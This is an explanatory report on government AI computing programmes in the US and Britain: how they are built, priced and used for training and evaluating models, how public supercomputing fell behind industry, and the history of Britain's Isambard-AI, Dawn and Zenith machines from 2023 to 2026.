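# Government computing infrastructure for developing and securely evaluating AI models

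## What a government AI computing programme consists of

A government AI computing programme gives researchers, public bodies and sometimes companies time on computers large enough to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The state pays for all or part of the computers, a university or national laboratory usually houses them, and a funding body decides who receives allocations of computing time. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. According to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the pilot connected over 400 research teams and educators to computers, data and models in its first 18 months. Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), overseen by the Department for Science, Innovation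 and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) sets aside over £1 billion to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030.

Governments also test models that other people have built. These structured tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation may use patient records or questions about weapons. It may also require a commercial model's unpublished weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Officials cannot run such evaluations on a machine that thousands of academics share, so they need a protected environment with much the same hardware as the open one.

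### The machine and the people who run it

Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, also called GPUs because they descend from graphics chips. An accelerator does many simple calculations at once, which suits AI because training and running a model consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. One example is NVIDIA's GH200, used in both Britain's Isambard-AI and Switzerland's national machine, Alps. It joins an accelerator to an ordinary processor, has 96 or 144 gigabytes of very fast memory, and draws between 450 and 1,000 watts depending on how the operator configures it.

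A large model does not fit in that memory. The larger version of Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities trained on Alps and released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The finished model takes up about 150 gigabytes, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). Training needs several times more memory because the machine also stores the corrections it is about to apply. So the engineers split the model over several chips, ran many copies of the split model on different batches of text, and had all the chips pool their corrections at every step.

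A cluster differs from the same chips scattered across laboratories because its chips can constantly exchange data. A thousand accelerators in fifty departments can run a thousand small experiments, but with the usual methods they cannot train one large model together, because every step would wait for the slowest link between them. In Isambard-AI, each GH200 has its own 200-gigabit network card (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, *Isambard-AI*, 2024). Even with a network of that kind, the Apertus team reached about 80 per cent of the speed that perfect scaling would have given on 4,096 chips, and only after repairing faults in the network software.

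Storage also has to be fast enough. The Apertus training text filled 63 terabytes, and thousands of chips read it at once while unrelated jobs used the same disks. Training speed varied between runs until the Swiss centre moved the data to flash drives. The job also saved a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, every 250 steps so that a crash would not lose days of work.

The available electrical power limits the size of a computing system. Isambard-AI's designers fitted 5,448 accelerators within a limit of 5 megawatts. Liquid cools the cabinets, and the target was for cooling and other overheads to add less than 10% to the computers' own electricity use. Alps takes its cooling water from a lake, and a storm that interrupted the supply was one of the events that disrupted the Apertus schedule.

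A computing programme also needs staff who can find and fix faults, though announcements seldom mention them. Without them, a government gets less computing from its chips than the specification implies. During Apertus's later training, programs running on the same node (a unit of four chips) sometimes picked the same network port at random and collided. The chance of a collision was about 0.6 per cent at small scale but about 78 per cent on 256 nodes, which made long jobs impractical until engineers found the cause. Coles and colleagues list similar faults in the operating system, the chip driver and the compiler, several of which caused serious problems only at large scale.

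### How training, running and testing load the machine

Training a large model ties up hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months, reads data in a steady stream, and halts when one part fails. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose, takes few chips and little time. Inference, which means running a model, splits into separate requests that a handful of chips can answer, so fast loading and fast replies matter more than having thousands of chips work in step. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues add a fourth kind of work, experimentation, which consists of short interactive jobs that may still need many chips. The scheduling software on Isambard-AI has to fit all four on one machine. DSIT therefore wants tightly connected supercomputers for training, and rented cloud computers mainly for inference and other work that is easy to spread across machines.

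Evaluation is inference plus marking, and for language models it used to take fairly little computing. For tests made up of fixed questions, researchers have cut the computing 100- to 200-fold and still ranked the models in nearly the same order, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). An agent, which is a model that works through a long task on its own by running programs, reading the results and trying again, takes more computing to test because the tester has to run the whole task. The best general method for reducing the computing in agent tests cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Some tests also require the agent to train models. One such test, a set of 75 data-science contests that each run for 24 hours on one accelerator, takes 1,800 accelerator-hours for a single pass.

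Testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that an agent may use, which can lead them to underestimate what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, measured this effect in *More compute, more capability* by raising the cap on cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The longest tasks that the leading models could finish four times out of five went from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. Agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when allowed 10 million tokens or more. The tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a person would take, so a low cap first cuts off the longest tasks, which security officials have most reason to worry about.

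Spending more on a test does not always reveal more ability. On a healthcare test, the models AISI tested stopped improving within their usual budget. AISI finds that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. Hugging Face cites a web-browsing test on which one agent scored 40 per cent for $1,577 and another scored 42 per cent for $171. Cost also depends on the choice of model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which compares agents on AI research tasks, reports mean costs per task ranging from $3.90 to $89.90. For now, testers learn that a model has levelled off mainly by paying for the larger run, though AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. An agent may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so tests need repeating, which adds to the cost. Hugging Face estimates that running every test eight times would raise the cost of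 one public comparison of nine models from $40,000 to about $320,000.

### GPU-hours and what they buy

Programmes award and price computing in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one accelerator used for one hour, and a machine's yearly supply is:

GPU-hours per year = chips × 8,760 hours × share of time in use

A hypothetical machine with 1,000 GPUs that users keep busy 80 per cent of the time would supply about 7 million GPU-hours a year (1,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.8). The other 20 per cent of the time is lost to maintenance, faults and gaps between jobs.

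For the demand side there is a rule of thumb. The European Commission (2025) offers it to developers who need to know whether a model crosses the thresholds in EU law:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of calculations each parameter takes part in for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, take place while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the machine works out the correction.

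Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives 6.74 × 10²⁴, 7 per cent more.

The number of GPU-hours a job needs is its total calculations divided by the number a chip sustains per hour in practice. Coles and colleagues measured 723 tokens a second on each chip. At 6 × 70 billion calculations per token, that is about 304 trillion calculations a second, or 31 per cent of the GH200's rated peak of 990 trillion in the 16-bit number format common in training. At that pace a GPU-hour yields about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ calculations and the whole job needs about 5.8 million GPU-hours. The real run took over 6 million, which is more than ten months of the invented machine's output. The shortfall from peak speed is separate from the idle fifth in the capacity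 formula, since a chip can be in use all day and spend much of that time waiting for data.

The rule needs adjusting for newer methods. Many models now use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token, so *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is adjusted according to its scores, takes more computation per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) replaces the rule's six with eight or ten because the model first has to write the answers it learns from.

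Developing a model takes more computing than the final training run. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million GPU-hours of logged training for Apertus's successor, while the project's allocations totalled 9 million. The smaller figure excludes some training phases, later refinement, evaluation, side experiments and time when reserved chips sat idle. An agency that sized its awards from the formula alone would give its researchers far too little computing time.

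### Why one machine has several speeds

Governments advertise their machines in exaflops, and an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The term leaves open how exact each calculation is. Simulations of the climate or of nuclear weapons generally store each number in 64 bits, about 16 significant digits, because small errors can build up over many steps. AI models tolerate 16 bits, 8 or even 4, and a chip gets through far more of the short calculations in the same time. NVIDIA rates the GH200 as follows:

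| Number format | Peak speed, trillion calculations a second |
|---|---|
| 64-bit, general circuits | 34 |
| 64-bit, matrix circuits | 67 |
| 16-bit | 990 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 |

Sparsity doubles a chip's rated speed by skipping zeros, provided that half of a model's numbers are zero in a set pattern. The same chip's rated speed differs 116-fold between the top and bottom of the table.

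McIntosh-Smith and colleagues rate Isambard-AI at 21 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and about a quarter of an exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit figure for its 5,448 chips assumes sparsity; without it, the figure would be about 11 exaflops. The chips that trained Apertus sustained less than 8 per cent of their 8-bit rating with sparsity. DSIT states its targets in "AI exaflops". These can be used to rank two AI machines if both figures use the same format, but they are a poor guide to how long a training run will take.

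The gap also depends on which precision chip designers favour. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* describes a chip that is up to 50 per cent faster than its predecessor at 4-bit arithmetic because its designers sacrificed 64-bit performance. NVIDIA (2026) has since promised native 64-bit arithmetic in its Vera Rubin platform, which will power new machines at Los Alamos and other public laboratories. A laboratory that runs both simulations and AI has to ask for a chip's speed at both precisions.

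### Three levels of access

The sensitivity of the work determines where it may run. The Department of Energy's factsheet on its AI platform for science, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, refers to "open, restricted, and classified environments". For research on sensitive data, the middle level is usually a trusted research environment.

| Environment | Who may enter | What it may hold | What may leave |
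|---|---|---|---|
| Open research system | Researchers with an allocation, often through a university login | Public data, open models, ordinary research | Whatever the user chooses to take |
| Trusted research environment | Named people with approval for a particular project | Sensitive data such as patient records | Only results that staff have checked |
| Classified environment | People with security clearance, on approved premises | Government secrets and tests that involve them | Nothing without an official release |

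Even "open" access here requires an account and an identity check. Trained models are hard to classify under this scheme. A model trained on patient records may have memorised some of them, so staff must check its weights before release, as they would any other result. A company's unreleased model holds neither patient data nor state secrets, but a leak of its weights could seriously harm the owner, who will want a say in where a government tests it.

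### Who does what

In the United States:

- NSF leads NAIRR and funds a centre to coordinate it, though that centre buys no computers for researchers.
- The Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, several of which run the country's largest public supercomputers.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile and uses classified computers to do so.
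- The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models; it became CAISSI in 2026, when US agencies took up "super intelligence" as their term for AI.

In Britain and the European Union:

- DSIT sets computing policy and pays for AIRR.
- UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, runs competitions for computing time.
- AISI tests advanced models, and DSIT has promised it dedicated computing for the purpose.
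- The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers together with European states.
- The European Commission's AI Office enforces EU rules on general-purpose models.

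## Public supercomputers and the growing gap with industry, 1985 to 2023

### Machines for universities and machines for weapons

In the early 1980s an American academic who needed a supercomputer usually had to borrow one. Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, relied on favours from military laboratories and trips to Germany to study black holes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Network Gives U.S. a Chance to Catch Up* (1985). NSF had equipped universities with current computers through the 1950s and 1960s but stopped in 1972. Time magazine reported that by 1985 the governments of France, Germany, Britain and Japan were all subsidising supercomputers for their leading universities. America's supercomputers were mostly in the weapons laboratories, which restricted who could use them. Walsh's *Connecting Minds in a Multimedia Episteme* (2010) describes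 a campaign by university physicists to loosen the laboratories' control over them.

In 1983, Smarr and seven colleagues sent NSF an unsolicited proposal for a supercomputing centre. NSF set up an office for advanced scientific computing the following year, according to NCSA, the centre that resulted from the proposal. In February 1985, NSF announced $200 million over five years for four centres, at Princeton, San Diego, Illinois and Cornell. A fifth, in Pittsburgh, came later, according to Science 360's *Did you know* (2017).

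Scientists anywhere in the country could apply for time, and other scientists judged the larger requests. The centres also had to compete for their own funding. After four years, NSF refused Princeton's request for another $70 million, and The Scientist reported that the centre's officials were scrambling to survive. The remaining four centres cost $70.9 million in 1995, according to the Computing Research Association (CRA). That September, a panel led by Edward Hayes of Ohio State University delivered NSF's *Report of the Task Force* (1995) on their future. The panel found the centres still valuable but in need of a new focus. It wanted them to bid again for their funding, because it thought no research programme should renew itself indefinitely without peer review (CRA called these "common-sense observations").

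The Energy Department's weapons laboratories needed better simulations after the United States held its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992. Designers could no longer check their calculations against new explosions, so they had to rely on simulations to confirm that ageing warheads still worked. In the mid-1990s the department began the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, which paid manufacturers to build much faster machines for its three weapons laboratories. The first, ASCI Red at Sandia, passed a trillion calculations a second. Staff with security clearance used these machines for work on the stockpile, and no outside panel allocated time on them. America's allies often used their national supercomputers for nuclear research as well, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which counts Japan's £585 million Fugaku among the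 more clearly civilian exceptions.

The Energy Department still runs both open science machines, such as Frontier at Oak Ridge, and closed ones, such as El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore. Governments that want AI computing today generally choose one of these arrangements or try to combine them.

### How deep learning moved the largest machines into companies

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) starts from the observation that until about 2011 AI researchers mostly used the same general-purpose processors as everyone else, and so competed mainly on ideas. In 2012 the winners of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, trained their entry on graphics chips. Their method, deep learning, passes data through many layers of adjustable numbers, and it kept improving as researchers used more computing power. The paper cites an estimate that the computing power used in AI then doubled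 every 3.4 months, compared with every two years before. Later estimates put the doubling time nearer six months, but even at that rate university budgets fell far behind.

A supercomputer designed for simulation was a poor substitute. Fugaku has no GPUs. On the standard 64-bit test it runs at nearly the speed of Eagle, a Microsoft machine (0.44 exaflops against 0.56), but in the 8-bit arithmetic that suits AI, Eagle is almost seven times as fast. The comparison comes from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, who traced how the largest systems changed hands:

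| | Summit, leading AI machine in 2019 | Colossus, leading AI machine in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | US Energy Department | xAI, a private company |
| Accelerators | 27,648 | 200,000 |
| Power | 13 megawatts | about 300 megawatts |
| Hardware cost | about $200 million | about $7 billion |

Companies had found that bigger models attracted customers, which attracted investment, which paid for bigger machines. Governments had no such cycle, and their budgets grew slowly. They usually built a few systems for research, while a large technology company might build dozens to train models and serve millions of users. Between 2019 and early 2025, the speed of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. Over six years, that difference raises the ratio of company to public speed about eightfold. El Capitan, the fastest public machine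 in the data, had 22 per cent of Colossus's speed.

### Measuring the gap

Ahmed and Wahed studied how deep learning changed who publishes AI research, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated the 2012 contest as an unexpected event that affected AI but left other fields, such as software engineering, mostly unchanged. Using those fields for comparison, they applied a statistical method called generalised synthetic control to estimate how much each group would have published in AI had deep learning not taken off. Compared with that estimate, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

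The study's design provides good evidence that deep learning changed who publishes, but weaker evidence that computing power was the reason, because the same firms also held private data and were hiring professors (180 from North American universities between 2004 and 2018). To separate these explanations, Ahmed and Wahed compared the wording of papers. They found that large firms were more concentrated in deep learning than universities were, and they attribute the divergence to computing only "in part".

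*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measured computing more directly. It examined the quarter of some 650 notable models that used the most computing for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company staff built 81 per cent in 2022. Universities working alone produced one of that year's 23 new models with more than a billion parameters. The researchers left out models that qualified as notable only through wide use, because including them could favour companies, whose products reach more people.

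In papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, groups with company authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other groups did, and about 30 per cent of company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. Such comparisons are limited because many papers disclose too little about the computing they used. In a random sample of 519 papers, Besiroglu and colleagues could work out the training computation for only 109 models. Public supercomputers did little to close the gap. The largest language-type model led by an academic team, a protein model trained partly at Oak Ridge, used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the largest company model.

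Academics kept publishing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. Of these, 4,851 had senior authors at universities and 1,425 had senior authors at companies. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but only about one paper in six disclosed a number. When Hao and colleagues asked the researchers behind 140 papers, 46 per cent had used more GPUs than they had reported. Even so, a survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) also found that a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time.

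Universities write most of the papers, but mainly about models that companies have trained. Allen and Taufer report that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI could identify none from academia. The companies' share was above 90 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford figures cited in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026).

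Pilz and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, have compiled the fullest data on who owns AI supercomputers. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and press reports for AI systems at least 1 per cent as fast as the leading machine at the time. Companies owned less than 40 per cent of the total capacity they found in 2019 and about 80 per cent in early 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent, and the rest had mixed ownership. The search found only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so one missing machine could change these shares. But governments announce their computers, whereas companies often conceal theirs, which suggests that the true public share was even lower.

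That 15 per cent, for March 2025, is the newest figure that separates public from private owners. Epoch AI has since counted chips by company and estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The other 29 per cent includes the national laboratories, Chinese firms, smaller cloud companies and xAI. The 15 per cent figure covers large machines, while the newer estimate covers all the chips Epoch can trace, so the newer estimate can't be used to update the public share, but it does rule out a large public recovery.

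### The American and British plans of 2023

Both governments had commissioned plans by the time the later studies appeared. Congress had ordered the American plan in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. A task force co-chaired by NSF and the White House science office consulted for 18 months (Science Gateways, 2023) and published its plan for NAIRR on 24 January 2023. The White House (2023) said the newest AI research was often out of reach for anyone outside well-resourced companies and universities.

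The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years, the period in which the NAIRR was to reach its initial operating capacity. Congress would divide about $2.25 billion of this among several agencies for computing, data and other resources, MeriTalk reported. That leaves $350 million, or a little under $60 million a year, for everything else. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the governance as "cooperative stewardship", in which federal bodies contribute machines and datasets that researchers reach through a single portal. The plan aimed to spur innovation, widen the range of people in AI, build national capacity and advance trustworthy AI. It also provided for ethical review and privacy protection, as Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure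 of a National AI Research Resource* (2023) noted.

The sum was large for academic computing, but six years of the resource budget would have bought less than a third of the AI supercomputer Colossus. Congress did not provide the money, and NSF opened a much smaller pilot in January 2024.

Ministers launched the UK government's *Future of Compute Review* (2022) in June 2022 and published it in March 2023, six weeks after the American plan. Its official summary calls for long-term direction, immediate investment and more skilled staff. Zoubin Ghahramani, who chaired the panel, was both a Cambridge professor and a vice-president of research at Google, according to techUK's *Future of Compute Review report published*. Britain's national supercomputer ran at 20 petaflops, a fiftieth of an exaflop, when America's Frontier had already passed one exaflop, according to HPC-UK's *UK Exascale Project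 Summary* (2023).

Two of the ten recommendations mattered most for AI. One was an exascale machine, built in stages and complete by 2026. The other was a dedicated AI research resource, the origin of AIRR, which was to open by the summer of 2023 with 3,000 top-grade accelerators, Tech Monitor reported. The panel was giving ministers a few months to set up a kind of service the country had never had. The spring budget promised around £900 million towards the two, "subject to the usual business case processes", a condition quoted in EPCC's *UK Exascale comes a big step closer*.

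That condition annoyed some of the people who would use the machines. Times Higher Education's *The UK’s lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute* complained that British scientists had to lobby and plead a special case for every purchase, which had produced a fragmented and underpowered set of computers. GovAI (2023), an AI policy research centre, objected that the review gave the risks of AI only one short paragraph, with no recommendation, even though computing hardware is a convenient point at which to oversee dangerous AI because it is concentrated, countable and hard to copy.

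### The case for public computing and its objections

Supporters of public computing rely on four premises, and each has drawn a serious objection.

Companies have little reason to train models for tropical diseases or for languages whose speakers have little money. Besiroglu and colleagues would direct public computing to such work and to risky ideas that may not be profitable. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) compares this use of public computing with the federal government's support for astronomy and physics.

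Researchers can instead adapt models that companies have released, and most already do. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's downloadable Llama models were used more than any others, and that only 13 per cent of the papers they studied dealt with pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. More hardware also does not reliably produce better science. In the same data, the number of GPUs was only modestly linked with citations, although total computing power was linked more strongly. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title from papers on language processing.

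Open models and a few chips are enough for much research, but not for anyone who needs to choose what goes into a model from the start, such as which languages it learns and which texts it omits. Training Switzerland's Apertus took over 6 million GPU-hours, and a researcher with four GPUs running day and night would need about 170 years to match that. Companies also release open models only while they see an advantage in doing so, for instance because outsiders find bugs and new recruits arrive already trained. A public machine does not guarantee that neglected research gets done. That depends largely on the rules for allocating its time, and Allen and Taufer worry that universities now steer their hiring and teaching towards whatever a few national priorities will fund.

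**Outsiders should be able to check what companies build.** Customers cannot easily judge an AI model's risks, so its maker has little commercial reason to look for them. Besiroglu and colleagues add that academics are freer to publish bad news, and mention a critical 2021 paper on language models that reportedly led to one of its Google authors losing their job. They also estimate that all-company teams were about 32 percentage points less likely to release their code than all-academic teams, though the estimate is based on only 94 papers.

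Even with enough chips, however, a professor cannot inspect a model whose weights a company keeps secret. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge this and also propose independent auditing and structured access, in which the company lets outsiders probe a model through a controlled connection. Either might produce more scrutiny per pound than a new supercomputer. But testers still need computing to run the tests, and long agent tasks have made that expensive. A government can pay for this computing but not for the company's permission, which testers also need.

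**The country needs people who can work at this scale.** Using large clusters takes skills in parallel computing that doctoral students, working alone or in small groups, seldom pick up. A public machine gives them somewhere to learn. Companies then hire many of these students, so taxpayers cover part of the industry's training costs. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the aim, because it increases the number of skilled people in the country but does little to help universities compete with the companies.

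The training that comes with using public supercomputers has been unevenly spread. Anderson, in *Supercomputer Installations Gearing Up For Next Decade*, recalls early fears that NSF's centres would cater to a computational elite, which seemed to fade as medical researchers and others joined the physicists. The fears were partly justified. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at America's most research-intensive universities made up about 71 per cent of the users of national academic computing and used roughly three-quarters of the time. NSF's present allocation scheme, ACCESS, offers beginners small awards with quick approval and has reached more than 2,000 institutions. Large awards still go through competitive review, which favours teams with experience and staff to write proposals.

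**A country should not depend on foreigners for an essential technology.** Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of AI supercomputing capacity, while Britain, Germany and Japan, all once prominent in public supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

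Public spending does least to satisfy this premise, because the money goes back to the same few suppliers. All ten of the most common GPU types in Hao and colleagues' papers came from NVIDIA. Frontier uses chips from AMD, which gives buyers a second supplier, but buyers outside the United States are still subject to American export rules. Projects that foreign governments support, which NVIDIA calls "sovereign AI", made up about 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies own most of them. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) reports the view of Stanford researchers that such projects give a government more control over where a machine is located and whose law applies to it, but little control over the technology inside.

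Controlling where a machine is located and which laws govern it still has some value. A government that owns a machine can decide who uses it this year, and the chips will keep working if a supplier later refuses to sell more, although the government cannot replace them with domestically made ones.

Critics of public supercomputers point to industry's scale. Companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a public machine that stays the same size loses about 70 per cent of its share of world capacity in a year. No national research budget can keep up, and a programme that promises to rival the leading companies will fail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*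 suggests that America and its allies pool their money with companies, noting that some oil and gas projects have cost $20 billion to $50 billion. But little of the case above requires the world's largest machine. Training Apertus, teaching students and running evaluations all need somewhere between four and 200,000 chips, the range in which universities have the least capacity.

Pilz and colleagues point out that researchers can use machines they don't own by renting time from companies, and that governments could give them vouchers for this instead of building mid-range machines. Few academics now have the money to rent. In the survey that Allen and Taufer cite, 85 per cent had no cloud budget, and renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than a university group can afford. Vouchers would give researchers a cloud budget and might cover these larger rentals, depending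 on how the price of renting compares with that of owning. A company would still control the machine, which matters little for a student's experiment but a good deal for patient records or weapons tests.

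## Britain's AI supercomputers, 2023 to 2026

After the *Future of Compute Review* of March 2023, the British government decided to own AI machines instead of renting them, and it wanted the first within a year. Britain's largest accelerator systems then had only a few hundred older chips each, according to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, who designed Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. AIRR's first two machines are Isambard-AI and the smaller Dawn, at Cambridge.

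### How Bristol built Isambard-AI

In July 2023 the government asked supercomputer operators whether any could house and run a large AI system within 12 months. Bristol could, because it was already buying a smaller machine, Isambard 3, in a modular data centre. Modular data centres come from the factory in sections, with power and cooling equipment included. The site, a car park on a science park at the edge of the city, had up to 5 megawatts of power available. Planning permission there took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre.

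Bristol proposed a machine with 3,000 accelerators. DSIT then asked for the largest machine that could run on 5 megawatts. Ministers announced the project on 13 September, seven weeks before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and safety research became one of the machine's priorities. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) won the contract in mid-October and worked with NVIDIA to fit 5,448 accelerators within the power limit.

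The first modular building arrived in pieces on 11 March 2024, and workers assembled it in 24 hours. By 26 March, a first phase of 168 chips was running and its factory tests had been repeated. The other 5,280 chips needed a second, larger building next door. In April, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wrote that they expected the whole machine to be in service by the end of the year.

It took longer. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, gave the number of chips at three dates:

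| Date | Isambard-AI | Dawn |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Under construction | About 400 Intel chips, for early users only |
| July 2025 | About 5,448 NVIDIA chips | About 1,024 Intel chips |
| April 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

AIRR officially launched in July 2025, 21 months after HPE won the contract and at least six months later than its builders had forecast. Some researchers got access sooner through a DSIT scheme that put many of the chips to use in the six months before the launch. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated AIRR for the government, called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" compared with the years that public infrastructure usually takes. That seems fair, despite the missed deadline, because the project began without a building.

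Isambard-AI's hardware and building cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the total, including electricity and staff, at more than £300 million over a working life of five to six years.

### Inside the machine

Each node of Isambard-AI holds four GH200 chips, which can address about 850 gigabytes of memory as a single pool. A trained model the size of Switzerland's Apertus, about 150 gigabytes, would fit on one node, though training it would take hundreds. With one network card per chip, a node can send 800 gigabits a second to the rest of the machine.

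The car park had about 550 square metres for the main system and all its transformers, pumps and chillers. HPE's custom-sized cabinets hold 440 accelerators each, compared with 32 in a comparable NVIDIA cabinet, so 12 were enough for the second phase. Air cooling is impractical for chips packed this densely, so metal plates carrying liquid draw off the heat. The liquid loop works with incoming water as warm as 32°C, so the designers expected to need refrigeration only about 2 per cent of the time in Bristol's mild climate. This leaves more of the 5 megawatts for computing.

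The main storage holds about 20 petabytes, all on flash drives, and can in principle deliver 2,500 gigabytes a second. At that rate the machine could read the 63-terabyte Apertus training text in about 25 seconds. A second system of about 3.5 petabytes keeps different groups' data apart and can serve it in several formats. Some nodes have their own drives for small jobs or sensitive data.

Many AI researchers have never used a supercomputer, so the designers copied the look of a commercial cloud service. Users sign in through a web page with their university password and can open an interactive notebook instead of submitting a job from a command line.

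Thousands of unrelated users share Isambard-AI, so the system needs to keep them separate. Its software can give a group of users, called a tenant, its own nodes, its own login computer and an administrator who chooses the group's software. The network hardware labels every packet with the number of the tenant's virtual network and blocks traffic between networks. Users cannot see or change this label. The main storage servers do not run users' programs, which removes one way of attacking them. Staff need strong authentication to manage the system, and an encrypted token limits each of them to particular actions.

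McIntosh-Smith and colleagues call this "soft" separation and planned to harden it. The designers considered threats from state-sponsored hackers and corporate spies. The arrangement suits academic projects that mainly need to avoid interfering with each other, but a company lending an unreleased model for testing would want more protection, because Bristol's administrators control the whole machine.

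### Dawn and Zenith at Cambridge

Dawn has less than a fifth as many chips as Isambard-AI and uses Intel accelerators, so researchers have to adapt software written for NVIDIA's. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase Cambridge's computing power sixfold with a Dell system that uses AMD's MI355X accelerators, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). The new machine, Zenith, opened that June. The University of Cambridge describes it as a platform for bringing simulation and AI researchers together.

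With Zenith, AIRR users can use chips from three manufacturers. DSIT wants this variety partly to prevent any single supplier from having too much power over the programme and partly to encourage competition. However, all three companies are American and subject to the same export rules.

Cambridge also designed the architecture of Sunrise, a £45 million machine for the UK Atomic Energy Authority at Culham. Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer* gives its power draw as 1.4 megawatts. Sunrise is for fusion research, so it adds little computing capacity for other work.

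### Cancellation, reinstatement and the twentyfold target

In 2023, Conservative ministers chose Edinburgh as the site for the exascale machine that the review had recommended. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the £800 million project, along with a further £500 million for AIRR, saying that its predecessor had promised money it had never budgeted. The Conservatives disagreed, and Salmon describes the argument over whether the funding existed as "protracted". Isambard-AI and Dawn were already under way and continued.

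The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 set a target of increasing AIRR's capacity at least 20-fold by 2030, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. That June, the Spending Review restored funding for the Edinburgh supercomputer, with up to £750 million. In July, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* set out up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030, including the Edinburgh money and over £1 billion for AIRR.

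DSIT planned to open the restored Edinburgh machine in 2027. It will replace ARCHER2, the existing national supercomputer, and run both simulations and AI. DSIT expected it to be powerful enough to rank among the world's five fastest computers of 2025. The reversal set British researchers back about a year on that timetable, and the delay will be longer if the schedule slips.

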